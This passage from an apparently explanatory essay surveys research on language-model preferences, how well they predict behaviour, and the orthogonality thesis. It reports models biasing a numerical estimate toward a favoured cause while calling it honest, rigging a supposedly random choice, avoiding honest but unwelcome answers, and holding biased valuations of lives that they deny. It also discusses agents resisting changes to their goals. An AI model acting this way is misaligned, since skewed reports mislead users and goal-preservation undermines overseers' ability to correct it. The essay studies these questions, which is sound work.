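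P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of the triples tested. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires.

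One of the tests closely resembles the example of the key, whose value follows from the reward for the door. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. For instance, the good ending might have a 70% chance from the first situation and a 20% chance from the second. They asked whether a model's utilities for the starting situations followed from its utilities for the endings, and found that this was increasingly true in larger models. The pattern disappeared when they substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is good evidence that some of these preferences depend on what a model takes to be likely, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers the good ending.

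Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred, without acting on the answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They almost always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, which was usually contemplative.

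More capable models again had more consistent preferences, but part of this result is fragile. Several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest bias, the correlation between capability and circular choices on the questions weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60. On a set of tasks from various occupations, it weakened to −0.25, which could easily have been chance.

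*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) similarly found that models made coherent economic choices, but that irrelevant features also affected those choices. Estimated risk aversion varied by nearly a factor of four between model families.

A coherent set of choices can also hide errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of predicting models' choices. Estimating preferences and imperfections in decision-making together gave the best predictions. The best-fitting preferences also differed from those the researchers had intended the models to have.

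### Do these preferences guide what models do?

An agent that really wants an outcome should work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by having seven models produce essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They first measured each model's preferences, which predicted its further choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high for one version of the work and low for the other. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes compared the two versions.

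| What differed between the two versions | How often judges chose the first version | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could evidently write better when something in the prompt called for it, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve their writing. With 8,400 comparisons, a large effect would have shown up. But when success would have funded something plainly harmful, judges preferred the resulting text to the version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

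*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 organisations and causes, and found that how well these preferences predicted behaviour depended on the behaviour. When a simulated user asked where to donate, the models' advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about the organisations and causes they liked less. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the organisations, two models did slightly better for those they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear effect. Even the clearest difference was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks that required tools, no model did reliably better for organisations it preferred, though that experiment was too small to detect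 a modest effect.

Advice is close to stating a preference, so a model's advice could match its stated preferences even if those preferences affected little else. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Value Leakage* that preferences can affect other behaviour. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 should have ignored the bet, but it revised one estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, then 36 million. The good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. The model's summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

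In another of their experiments, a group of friends asked a model to choose between two activities at random. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activity it had rated more highly elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could consult a clock, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often read the time before deciding which activity that time would stand for. With a coin to toss, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models were choosing what they thought best for the friends.

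An agent with a goal typically changes its means to reach the same result, and the giraffe estimates and the clock both look like examples of this. A goal is much harder to see in the choices that Zhou and Ackerman measured, since a model that ranks one outcome above another but makes no extra effort for it isn't trying to bring it about. The two sets of results are compatible, because a preference may influence a judgment that could reasonably go either way while training to be helpful keeps effort high whatever the reward. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar about effort, but also suspect that the preferences may be only learned associations. In a small further experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into transferring money to recipients they favoured, so preferences may affect effort in some settings.

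### A value belief or a trained disposition?

None of these tests can show whether a model chooses an outcome because it believes the outcome is good or because training gave it a tendency to choose such outcomes. Either would produce consistent choices, and either could affect advice and estimates. Buchanan and Foster showed that consistency is weak evidence of belief. They trained an open model to have two specific levels of risk aversion and accurately recovered both from choices that were not in its training data, though the model needed no belief about the merits of caution to make those choices.

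Looking inside the models helps only a little. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple formula to predict two models' preferences from their internal activity. They were looking for a representation of how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like. Such a representation could encode either a belief about value or the strength of a desire, just as a stored 5 for ice cream could. The representation also depended on which character the model was playing, and strengthening it in a model playing an evil character made the model more evil.

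Researchers can separate a model's beliefs about facts from its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be to justify the decision. If a model recommends an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain, it must treat getting wet as far worse than carrying the umbrella. But the method doesn't explain why the model has that preference.

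Some preferences clearly follow from a belief. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they believed they were, and that this preference changed when they were led to believe they were a different one. This still fits the Humean pattern, because a model's constant preference for itself, combined with its belief about which model it is, would produce the result.

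GPT-4o's valuation of lives points more towards a trained disposition. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. If the denial expressed what it believed to be good, its choices came from something else. But training could also have produced the denial. A more useful experiment would be to give a model good arguments that one of its preferences was mistaken, without telling it what to choose, and check whether its choices, advice and estimates all changed. If only its statements changed, the preference would look like a disposition. If everything changed, we would still have to rule out that the model had taken the arguments as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

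### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says we cannot count on a very intelligent agent to work out what is good and pursue it, though we might expect this if beliefs about what is good produce goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book, quotes a reviewer's objection that if some moral facts motivate whoever grasps them, a sufficiently intelligent being would act morally. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate.

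Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, writes that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory but "does not presuppose it". He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

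Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

*the domain of orthogonality*, a forum essay, objects that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. They would if any good enough investigator were bound to discover those truths and could not have a stronger contrary desire. Bostrom needs only one of these conditions to fail, and an engineer could probably make the second fail by giving the agent an overriding desire. His claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume's theory therefore seems right, though the thesis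 does require that a desire can sometimes outweigh beliefs about what is good.

Pollock's theory is also consistent with the thesis, because a designer could give his agent almost any likes. To get an agent that counts sand, the designer would make it enjoy counting sand and let it discover that it does. But under this theory, a designer could not fix the agent's particular goals and then add intelligence without affecting them. For example, as the sand-counting agent learned more, it might discover that it preferred counting shells.

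This also affects Bostrom's claim that most agents have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has the goal later. He excludes subgoals, which an intelligent agent will often revise when it learns something. An agent of Pollock's kind could revise nearly all its goals in this way, so it would have no reason to resist evidence that one of them was a mistake. It might still resist a change in its likes. As with the sand-counting pill, that depends on whether its designer makes it judge the future by the likes it has now or by those it will have then.
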